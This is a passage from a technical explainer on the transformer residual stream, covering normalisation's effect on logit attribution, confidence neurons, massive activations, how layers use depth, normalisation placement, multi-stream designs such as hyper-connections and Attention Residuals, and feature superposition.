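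The same division applies to every direction at that position, so it can change the probabilities but not which token has the highest logit. If the only other candidate token has a logit of 0 both times, the first token's probability falls from 86% to 71%. So a write that is orthogonal to every token's unembedding vector can still make the model's prediction less certain.

This interaction also occurs inside the network, because each layer normalises what it reads. A large write therefore weakens what every later layer reads from earlier writes at that position. The strength of the connection between two layers depends on everything else in the stream, which makes it harder to treat that connection as a fixed virtual weight.

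### The error in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution gives each write its own share of a logit, but $\sigma$ depends on all the writes together. The standard solution is to record $\sigma$ during the run and treat it as a constant. For a write $c$, a final stream $r$ and a token's unembedding vector $w$, the attribution is then

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{c - \mu_c \mathbf{1}}{\sigma_r} \cdot w$$

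where $\mu_c$ is the mean of the write's coordinates and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the final stream's. (Researchers usually fold the gain into $w$ first.)

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare this with the write's *direct effect*, which is how much the logit changes when they subtract the write just before the final normalisation:

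$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r) \cdot w - \text{LN}(r - c) \cdot w$$

No later layer can respond to the subtraction, but the scale can. The two measures differ a lot in the example:

| Write | Direct logit attribution | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0, 0, 2) | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| Attention (0, 2, 0, −1) | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| MLP (3, 0, 0, −3) | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 1.79 | 0.97 |

The MLP write accounts for 1.34 of the logit, but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.37. The deletion also reduces the standard deviation from 2.24 to 0.71, so normalisation scales up the remaining writes about threefold. The embedding slightly lowers the centred score, but deleting it also lowers the logit, because its fourth coordinate partly cancels the other writes and the stream is longer without it.

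The gap between the two measures is

$$\text{DE}(c) - \text{DLA}(c) = s \left( \frac{1}{\sigma_r} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{r-c}} \right)$$

where $s$ is the centred score of everything else in the stream. So the approximation is good when a write barely changes the scale, and also when the rest of the stream has a score near zero.

The example exaggerates the problem because it has only three writes, so each is a large part of the stream. But the problem is also large in GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues computed both measures for every attention head in that model on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average gap between the measures was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

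This is an error only when people use direct logit attribution to predict what would happen without the component, as they often do. Its terms add up exactly to the logit the model produced, while direct effects generally don't. The 49% figure may not apply to the difference between two tokens' logits, which many studies measure instead, because $s$ is then the difference between two scores and could be smaller, which would make the error smaller too.

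### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

If the final scale were a fixed number, the two measures would agree exactly. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried to build a model with a fixed scale. Folding the mean subtraction, gain and bias into the neighbouring weights leaves only the division by $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ doesn't vary much from token to token, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, Heimersheim replaced it with its average.

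Doing this in all layers at once damaged the model beyond repair. Replacing one normalisation step at a time worked, with fine-tuning (a little further training) after each replacement so that the remaining weights could adjust. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They first replaced the normalisation before the MLPs, then that for the query and key inputs, then that for the value inputs, and finally the step before the unembedding. An extra term in the training objective penalised differences in $\sigma$ between positions. Without it, the procedure worked only on the smallest model.

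On filtered text from the Pile, a standard dataset, the models without normalisation had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparable models with it, where all losses were between 2.4 and 2.9. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 to 93 million parameters, so removing normalisation makes the models modestly worse. The largest model also failed on a few sequences in the unfiltered Pile. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but its average was 130, apparently because it assigned very high probability to some wrong tokens.

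In GPT-2 Small without normalisation, the error in direct logit attribution was 0.00%, as it must be when the path from the final stream to the logits is linear. The control model, which had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm, had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the error.

The result for *attribution patching* was more surprising. Ordinary patching requires a separate run for each activation a researcher wants to replace. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the output:

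$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. Normalisation breaks that assumption, most obviously when the change points along the stream vector, because lengthening the vector doesn't affect what the layers read. Researchers therefore suspected that normalisation was a main cause of the method's errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of several people a sentence refers to. They patched the stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to do badly, and the estimates were no better without normalisation. The errors probably come from the nonlinearities that remain in the model, the attention softmax and the MLPs' nonlinear functions.

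### Neurons that set confidence

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP have large output weights but hardly affect the relative sizes of the logits. Training usually penalises large weights, so one would expect useless ones to shrink. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) shows that these neurons act through the final normalisation.

GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so every direction in the stream could affect the output, but about a dozen have almost no effect. The neurons write almost entirely into this small subspace. Their writes make the stream longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. The write $(4, -4, -4, 4)$ did this in the example. Stolfo and colleagues call these neurons *entropy neurons*, after the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which is high when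 the probability is spread over many tokens. Others call them *confidence neurons*.

To test the explanation, they fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once letting the final scale respond and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six confidence neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale constant, so it would make these neurons look almost irrelevant.

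One use of these neurons is to hedge. When a text repeats itself, induction heads predict that the repetition will continue, and the confidence neurons make the model less certain of that prediction. This increases the loss slightly if the repetition continues, but greatly reduces it if the repetition stops.

Confidence neurons stop working in a model with a fixed scale, as expected. Baroni and colleagues found the same three in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing normalisation. Fixing them at their average values changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalisation. The effect was also weaker in the control model, so fine-tuning accounts for part of the change. The model without normalisation was overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of these neurons fully explains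 the overconfidence.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) suggests another cause. Without a final normalisation, doubling the last stream doubles every logit. If the correct token already has the highest logit, this makes it more probable and lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the logits up. A final normalisation prevents this because the logits no longer depend on the stream's length. In the paper's experiments, logits grew rapidly after the final normalisation was removed, unless a penalty held the stream to a fixed length. The penalty in Baroni and colleagues' method instead compares the stream's length at each position with the current average, so the average itself may drift.

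### Do the GPT-2 results apply to current models?

GPT-2 is a 2019 model that uses LayerNorm, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. The algebra behind the attribution error carries over to newer models that use RMSNorm, which also divides by a quantity that depends on the whole stream. The size of the error may differ, because the 49% comes from attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. A single write in a larger model might change the scale less, or more if a few writes dominate the stream.

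Stolfo and colleagues found confidence neurons in newer designs as well, namely Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds mostly the same confidence neurons, with similar weights, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It concludes that these neurons can't explain why the two models differ in confidence. Similar weights aren't enough to show this, because the neurons could still be active to a different degree.

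The evidence on removing normalisation is more limited. Kanavalau and colleagues trained RMSNorm models with 1 to 30 million parameters and gradually removed all the normalisation except the final step, which raised the loss by about 0.7 to 1.5%. This shows that removal can work for RMSNorm as well as LayerNorm, but these models are far smaller than even GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues needed a lot of tuning to extend removal from the smaller GPT-2 models to the larger ones.

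Heimersheim took the success in GPT-2 Small as evidence that treating the scale as constant "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". The later results make this hard to accept in general. A model that can learn to work without normalisation may still have used it before, and the confidence neurons show that GPT-2 did. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes a clearer case in models with only 4,051 parameters, which have to infer a hidden cause from its effects. The stream records which way the evidence points, and the final LayerNorm helps to turn this into approximately the correct probability, so treating the scale as constant in these models would miss part of the calculation.

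### Massive activations

The most extreme effects of normalisation occur at the first token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few numbers in the stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 numbers in a layer's output were this large. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Some other models have them only at the first token.

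These *massive activations* occur at very few tokens, whereas the outlier coordinates that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah traced to the Adam optimizer are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues used a standard definition to identify 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B, and none contained massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace how massive activations arise. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it on every prompt and pushes its stream towards a particular direction. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in the second of the 32 blocks responds very strongly to that direction. It is a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the stream, so its output grows with the square of how closely the input matches that direction. The result stays in the stream until the MLP in block 31 writes nearly the opposite vector and cancels it.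 The token's identity hardly matters, since in seven Llama and Qwen models over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

The details are still disputed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also attributes the phenomenon to the weights of one layer's RMSNorm and MLP. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation from earlier that year holds for only a few models. It proposes a simpler trigger for massive activations, a single coordinate of the MLP's input passing a threshold.

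Normalisation then shrinks everything else at that position to nearly zero. Suppose two first tokens have streams $(4, 2, 0, -2)$ and $(0, -1, 3, 1)$, and an MLP adds 2,000 to the first coordinate of each. RMSNorm turns them into $(2, 0.002, 0, -0.002)$ and $(2, -0.001, 0.003, 0.001)$, so later layers read almost the same vector from both. Many attention heads use this nearly constant vector as a default target, so they put much of their attention on the first token whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*.

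Trained models depend on these values. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Accuracy didn't change when they set the activations to their average values instead, so the activations carry almost no information about the text.

Massive activations are one way to create attention sinks, but not the only one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and normalised each layer's output as well as its input. The largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 520, the model predicted text slightly better, and attention sinks were almost as common as before. Baroni and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Medium when they removed normalisation. The length of the first token's stream fell from a peak of about 3,600 to between about 300 and 500, but 45% of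 heads still treated the first token as a sink, compared with 55% originally.

Such large values can make averages and similarity scores misleading. *Cosine similarity*, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The two streams above have a cosine similarity of −0.25 before the MLP adds 2,000 and more than 0.9999 afterwards. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged the stream over all the tokens and got a similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random ones. Getting meaningful results required leaving out the first position. Replacing the activation at that position also broke the model's attention for the rest of the text.

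Coordinates that are large at every token cause a similar problem, and excluding the first position doesn't solve it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five "rogue" coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and one other model. In XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. These coordinates did not influence the models' predictions to the same degree. Standardising every coordinate to the same mean and spread across tokens largely fixed the problem and made the similarities agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

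## How does the balance between layers change with depth?

Pre-norm gives every layer an input of about the same length, so early and late layers tend to write vectors of similar length unless training gives the late layers larger weights. The stream keeps getting longer, so a vector of the same length changes the stream's direction less in later layers.

How quickly this happens depends on the angle between each write $w$ and the stream $h$:

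$$\lVert h + w \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2 + 2\, h \cdot w$$

If every write has length 1 and is orthogonal to the stream, the last term is zero, and the stream has length $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ writes (counting the embedding as the first). The next write turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 27 degrees after 4 writes and 7 degrees after 64. If every write points along the stream instead, the length after $n$ writes is $n$, and no write turns the stream.

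Even a small overlap matters, because the last term grows with the stream's length. If each write has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the stream, the stream's length after 100 writes is about 17.5, compared with 10 for orthogonal writes, and from there it grows almost linearly.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that growth in the residual stream's norm is hard to avoid, because writes in a space with thousands of dimensions are unlikely to keep opposing the stream strongly enough to prevent it. Early in training, layers' outputs tend to resemble their inputs, so the norm's growth with depth can be close to linear.

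Late layers could compensate by writing longer vectors, but Figliolia and Millidge see two obstacles. Normalisation fixes the length of a layer's input, so a longer write requires larger weights, which most training recipes penalise through *weight decay*. Normalisation also removes the stream's length from that input, so a layer can match the stream's length only on average and will write too much for some tokens and too little for others. Writes still became much longer towards the end of the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models that Lombardo and colleagues studied.

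### Do late blocks do less?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten grade-school maths problems. For each block, they divided the length of its combined attention and MLP write by the length of the stream before it. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few blocks. Attention writes dropped the most.

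The direction of the writes changed at about the same depth. For much of the first half, writes tended to point against the stream, which suggests erasure. In the second half, they tended to point along it, strengthening what was already there. Lombardo and colleagues found that writes are nearly orthogonal to the stream. Both findings can be true, because a small cosine can still have a consistent sign.

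Csordás and colleagues tested what late blocks contribute by running each prompt twice, skipping one block the second time. Skipping a block in the second half of the network barely changed what later blocks wrote, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier block did. They also skipped blocks only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping second-half blocks this way had little effect, except for a few blocks at the very top. Late blocks therefore seem to adjust the prediction at their own position, mostly independently of each other.

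Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a block near the end has few later blocks to influence. But that would produce a gradual decline, and the change around the middle was abrupt.

Lad and colleagues found, according to Csordás and colleagues, that skipping a block or swapping two neighbouring ones does little harm to performance, except near the start and end of the model. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's blocks with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but a larger loss on maths. So whether late blocks seem dispensable depends on the task.

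A small change in the stream can have a large effect on the output. Suppose the final stream is $(100, 1, 0, 0)$ and the only two candidate tokens have the unembedding vectors $(0, 100, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 100, 0)$. After RMSNorm, the logits are 2 and 0, so the first token has a probability of 88%. If a late layer also adds $(0, 0, 2, 0)$, the stream turns by only about 1 degree, but the logits become 2 and 4, and the second token now has a probability of 88%. The addition is tiny compared with the stream's first coordinate, but that coordinate doesn't affect which token has the higher logit.

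Csordás and colleagues' stronger claim is that models don't use their depth to build long chains of intermediate results. If they did, later blocks should matter more for harder problems. The researchers found no such shift across maths problems of varying difficulty, or across questions that require different numbers of facts in sequence. They also trained linear maps to predict the stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Blocks at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more blocks.

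The linear maps are weak evidence for this, because a deeper model could go through the same broad stages as a shallower one but do more within each. The result on difficulty is more direct, but it is based on only 20 examples per level. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use more depth. So a transformer can learn to use depth this way, even if Llama's pretraining doesn't seem to have encouraged it.

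### Measuring effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, summarise how much the stream changes across a model in a single number. They ran 10,000 passages through each of 16 models and averaged the stream over the tokens of each passage. For every pair of blocks, they then computed a similarity $S(\ell, m)$ between 0 and 1, which compares how the passages are arranged relative to each other at the two depths. For a model with $L$ blocks, their formula simplifies to

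$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{m=1}^{L} S(\ell, m)}$$

The result is $L$ if the streams at different blocks are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same.

Models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 blocks. This doesn't mean that they use only one or two blocks. Suppose that all writes are the same size and unrelated to each other. The stream after block $m$ then contains all $\ell$ writes that were there after an earlier block $\ell$, plus $m - \ell$ new ones, which gives a similarity of $\ell/m$. Putting this into the formula gives

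$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is always below 2. A model in which every block added something completely new would still get a very low score. Training doesn't change the scale of the score much either. OLMo-2-7B scored about 1.2 both with its trained weights and with random ones.

Comparing each model with $2L/(L+1)$ is more informative. Fifteen of the 16 models scored 20 to 44% below it, so their streams changed less from block to block than they would if the blocks' writes were unrelated. The main cause of the gap was similarity between the writes of different blocks. Differences in the size of the writes and the embedding's persistence in the stream didn't explain it.

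The massive activations at the first token can distort these measurements because they dominate the average over a passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream at the first token was up to 310 times its usual length. When Gahtan and colleagues measured the second token alone, the gap grew from 24% to 41%. Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference value, by 18%, but it fell to 27–42% below that value under every control they tried, including scaling all tokens to the same length before averaging. First-token spikes therefore don't explain the low scores, though the size of the gap depends on how one handles them.

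The similarity measure is also unaffected by rotations. If a block rotated the stream in the same way for every passage, the measure would show no change, even though later layers would receive quite different input. Gahtan and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to decide which blocks to delete.

### Where to put the normalisation

The discussion so far has covered models that normalise only the input to each layer. In the table, $F$ is an attention or MLP layer without its normalisation.

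| Placement | Update | Length of the stream | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $h + F(\text{Norm}(h))$ | Grows; writes can have any length | Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 |
| Original post-norm | $\text{Norm}(h + F(h))$ | Reset after every write | The 2017 transformer |
| Output norm inside the branch | $h + \text{Norm}(F(h))$ | Grows; learned gains set the length of writes | OLMo 2 |
| Peri-norm or sandwich norm | $h + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(h)))$ | Grows; learned gains set the length of writes | Gemma 2, GLM-4 |

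Original post-norm stops the growth but shrinks early writes. If a write is as long as the stream and orthogonal to it, normalising the sum multiplies everything already in the stream by $1/\sqrt{2}$. After ten such writes, an early layer's contribution has shrunk to 1/32 of its size. The training signal passing back along the same path shrinks too, which makes early layers hard to train. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between pre-norm and post-norm as a seesaw, because pre-norm avoids this problem but makes the inputs of neighbouring layers very similar.

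In placements with an output norm, late layers can also keep up with the growing stream through larger gains on their outputs. Training recipes usually exempt these gains from weight decay, so they can grow. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) found in *LayerRoPE* that the MLP output gains in Gemma 2 and GLM-4 increase with depth. Figliolia and Millidge consider this a poor solution because larger writes make the stream grow even faster and weaken the training signal in early layers.

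Srivastava and Kanan also trained models with different normalisation placements, tuning the learning rate separately for each. At 1.3 billion parameters, peri-norm averaged 51.6% on eight benchmarks and pre-norm 48.0%, while post-norm failed to train properly. The ranking changed in very deep, narrow models, where peri-norm got worse beyond 96 blocks while pre-norm kept improving up to 256. Neither peri-norm nor pre-norm is better in every case, at least in models this small.

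### Is growth a defect?

Most researchers who write about the residual stream's growth want to prevent it. Wenfang Sun and colleagues named the problem the "curse of depth" in 2025. To slow this growth, they proposed *Layer-Norm Scaling*, which multiplies a block's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, where $\ell$ is the block's index.

Figliolia and Millidge tried to make each write's effect independent of the stream's length. They scaled the stream to a fixed length before each layer, giving $\bar{h}_l$, and multiplied the result of the addition by the original scale $\rho_l$:

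$$h_{l+1} = \rho_l \left( \bar{h}_l + F_l(\bar{h}_l) \right)$$

A given output from $F_l$ now turns the stream by the same angle whether the stream is long or short. But training was unstable because, early on, each write partly pointed along the stream and multiplied its length by a factor above 1, which compounded over the layers. The final design therefore removes the part of each write that is parallel to the stream and controls the length of the rest. These models outperformed standard transformers, and the advantage increased with depth. In the standard models, the stream grew up to 120 times as long as in the new ones.

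Srivastava and Kanan take the opposite view, that growth reflects a learned code for depth. They examined the normalisation gains of 16 language models. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains before the MLPs increased from block to block, and the gain vector gradually changed direction. About 99% of its coordinates followed nearly the same curve. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern in size, direction or both, but it wasn't clear in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 or Gemma 7B. The gains before attention layers showed no clear pattern in any of the pre-norm models.

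The evidence doesn't establish that this is a code for depth. Each block has its own weights, so it doesn't need a signal of its depth. A larger gain also increases the size of the MLP's input, and usually of its output. The same pattern would appear if late blocks were just compensating for the residual stream's larger norm, as the defect view would predict.

The training results are harder to dismiss. LayerRoPE replaces the separate gain vectors with one shared vector $\gamma$, which it scales and rotates according to depth:

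$$\gamma_\ell = e^{\alpha} (\ell + 1)^{\beta}\, R(\theta_\ell)\, \gamma$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $R$ rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the block's index. LayerRoPE is named after RoPE, a common method that uses rotations to encode a token's position in the text. LayerRoPE applies these gains to both the input and the output of every layer.

The trained models scaled down each layer's input and scaled up its output. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's final variance was four times that of a pre-norm model and 14 times that of a model with Layer-Norm Scaling. LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every size, and it reached the pre-norm model's final loss with an estimated 3.4 times less compute. It was also the only method that kept improving strongly up to 512 blocks. DeepNet, an older design for very deep transformers, also improved at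 every depth, but its loss was higher.

The comparison is limited because Srivastava and Kanan trained these models without weight decay, so their pre-norm baseline lacked one of the two obstacles that Figliolia and Millidge blame for weak late layers. But LayerRoPE also helped in vision models and in a language model that reuses its layers in a loop, both trained with their standard recipes.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the stream can grow long without late writes becoming weak. If each write is orthogonal to the stream and a quarter as long, it turns the stream by 14 degrees and lengthens it by 3%. After 64 writes the stream is seven times as long, but the last write turns it as much as the first did. A write's effect depends on its length relative to the stream. Figliolia and Millidge control that ratio directly, and LayerRoPE's amplified writes may raise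 it in late blocks. LayerRoPE's success therefore shows that growth needn't be harmful, but doesn't show that growth helps. In a test with 134 million parameters, scaling the gains by depth without any rotation gave about four-fifths of LayerRoPE's improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from adjusting the strength of reads and writes.

### Several streams: hyper-connections and mHC

A more radical option is to change the addition itself. Zhu and colleagues' hyper-connections keep $n$ streams for each token, often four, as the rows of a matrix $X$. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, a layer's update is

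$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + (H^{\text{post}}_l)^\top F_l(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l)$$

The row vector $H^{\text{pre}}_l$ contains the weights the layer uses to combine the $n$ streams into one input. $H^{\text{post}}_l$ sets how strongly the layer writes to each stream, and the $n \times n$ matrix $H^{\text{res}}_l$ mixes the streams with each other. Each stream starts as a copy of the embedding, and the model adds the streams together before the final normalisation and unembedding. With one stream and every weight fixed at 1, the model is an ordinary pre-norm transformer.

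The extra streams seem essential. In models with 1 billion parameters, learned weights on a single stream gave a slightly higher loss than plain addition (2.819 against 2.811), while four streams lowered the loss to 2.781.

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) use the same equation. To get nonnegative mixing matrices whose rows and columns sum to 1, the method makes all the entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. A product of such matrices has the same property, so mixing can't amplify the streams however deep the model is. Because 20 rounds only approximate these matrices, signals in a 27-billion-parameter model could still grow, but by a factor of at most about 1.6. The model's loss was 0.021 lower than with plain addition, and training took 6.7% longer. According to Sebastian Raschka, DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash both keep four streams.

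The "residual stream" of such a model could mean the whole matrix $X$, the sum of its rows, or the mixture that a particular layer reads. These can differ a lot. Suppose a layer writes a vector $w$ to two streams with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and the next mixing step keeps 80% of each stream and swaps the other 20% between them. The streams then contain $1.3w$ and $0.7w$. A later layer that reads only the first stream gets almost twice as much of $w$ as one that reads only the second.

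In general, layer $j$ receives layer $i$'s write multiplied by

$$H^{\text{pre}}_j\, H^{\text{res}}_{j-1} \cdots H^{\text{res}}_{i+1}\, (H^{\text{post}}_i)^\top$$

In a standard transformer this number is always 1. Here it varies from token to token, so a virtual weight between two layers has to include it. Direct logit attribution needs a similar factor for the path to the output. With exact mHC matrices, that factor would be the sum of the layer's write weights (2 in the example), because mixing wouldn't change the total. Since the real matrices are approximate, it's safer to record them and multiply them out. Patching "the stream" means replacing all $n$ rows, and anyone using a lens has to specify which combination of rows to decode.

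Analysing only one stream is risky, but the streams may not be equally important. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied small models with four streams and a lighter version of mHC. One stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote, and its vectors grew much longer than those of the other streams. The researchers also trained a *crosscoder*, a sparse dictionary that describes all four streams with one shared set of features. Most features were strongest in that same stream from about the fourth block on, although a different stream dominated in the earliest blocks.

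After the early blocks, these models also mixed their streams very little. When Alimaskina and colleagues switched off five-sixths of the mixing steps, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on text like the training data hardly changed, falling from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and rising from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On one other dataset, the large model got noticeably worse. Xie and colleagues had found that mixing accounted for most of the benefit of hyper-connections, 0.022 of a 0.027 reduction in loss. The two results are compatible if most of that benefit comes from the early mixing. But Alimaskina and colleagues' models are far smaller than DeepSeek V4, which may use its streams quite differently.

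The streams are numbered arbitrarily, because they start out identical and training determines which one dominates. Comparing "stream 2" in two separately trained models is therefore meaningless without first working out which streams correspond.

### Choosing among earlier writes: Attention Residuals

In Attention Residuals, the design that Kimi K3 uses, each layer reads a weighted mixture of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs $v_i$. *Depth Memory* (2026) and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) give the weights as

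$$\alpha_{i \to l} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i))}{\sum_{j<l} \exp(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j))}$$

The vector $q_l$ is a learned parameter of the reading layer and is the same for every token, but the weights still vary between tokens because the outputs $v_i$ do. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the mixture can't be longer than the longest vector in it, however many layers it combines. Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, trained a model with 48 billion parameters this way and found that the size of layers' outputs was more uniform across depth.

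Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a version that groups layers and stores less. The large experiments have about eight groups, according to Sebastian Raschka's *Attention Residuals*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model of this kind, with eight attention or MLP layers per group. In its developers' tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the design lowered the loss by about 0.017.

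In the full version, the nearest thing to a residual stream is the list of all earlier outputs. In the grouped version, it's a short list of group totals plus the running sum of the current group. In both versions, the strength of a connection between two layers now includes the weight $\alpha_{i \to l}$, and a later layer can exclude an earlier write by giving it a weight near zero. The erasure that Janiak and colleagues found, in which later heads write the negative of an earlier write, is therefore no longer the only way to remove information, and a search for opposing writes could miss information removed through the weights.

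Patching also becomes harder to interpret, because the same vector $v_i$ supplies the content and determines its own weight. Suppose a layer reads three outputs whose scores (the dot products in the formula) are all 0, so each has a weight of one third. If a researcher replaces one of them with a vector from another run, and the new vector's score is 2, its weight rises to 79%. The layer's input then changes both because the content is different and because the other two outputs have much smaller weights. To measure the effect of the content alone, the researcher has to hold the weights at their recorded values. In the grouped version, patching one write changes its group's total, which can change the weight of every other write in the group.

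## Can the stream hold more features than it has dimensions?

A stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model has to handle far more people, places, words and grammatical patterns than that. The usual explanation of how it does this combines two hypotheses, one about how features are represented and one about how many there are.

The *linear representation hypothesis* is about format. It holds that each feature has its own direction and that the stream is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

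$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i w_i$$

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split this into two claims. *Linear representation* is the claim that the formula holds. *Linear accessibility* is the claim that each feature has a fixed vector whose dot product with the stream recovers the feature's strength $f_i$ to within a small error. Steering relies on linear representation, while linear accessibility matters for later layers because a neuron's input weights compute such a dot product.

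The *superposition hypothesis* is that the features outnumber the $d$ dimensions and that a decoder can still recover their strengths. Features can be linear without being in superposition, since a model with 3,000 features and 4,096 dimensions could give every feature an orthogonal direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that evidence of linear features, such as successful steering, therefore doesn't establish superposition.

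Overlapping directions don't show that the stream holds more features than dimensions either. Suppose a layer writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, but a later layer can read "cat" with (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25) and recover both exactly, because each read vector is orthogonal to the other feature's write direction. When independent features outnumber the dimensions, no set of read vectors can recover all of them exactly.

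### How much do the features interfere?

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example of five features in two dimensions, with the feature directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both active with strength 1, reading either one gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the other adds 0.31 of interference.

Interference is much smaller in a high-dimensional space. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, positive or negative. Among a million such vectors, there are half a trillion pairs, and the pair furthest from perpendicular would be off by only about 6 degrees. The number of random directions that can all be perpendicular to each other within a given tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

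But the interference from active features adds up. When $k$ features are active with strength 1, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical reading error is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. The table applies this to a stream with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, where a later layer treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5.

| Active features | Typical reading error | Inactive features that look present |
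|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.11 | About 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | About 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | About 156,000 |

So superposition works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that few of them are active at once. With 100 active features and an error of 0.16, false positives would outnumber true positives seven to one. Normalisation doesn't help, because it rescales the signal and the error equally.

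Training can't reduce the average overlap much below that of random directions. The minimum possible average squared dot product between $n$ unit vectors is

$$\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}$$

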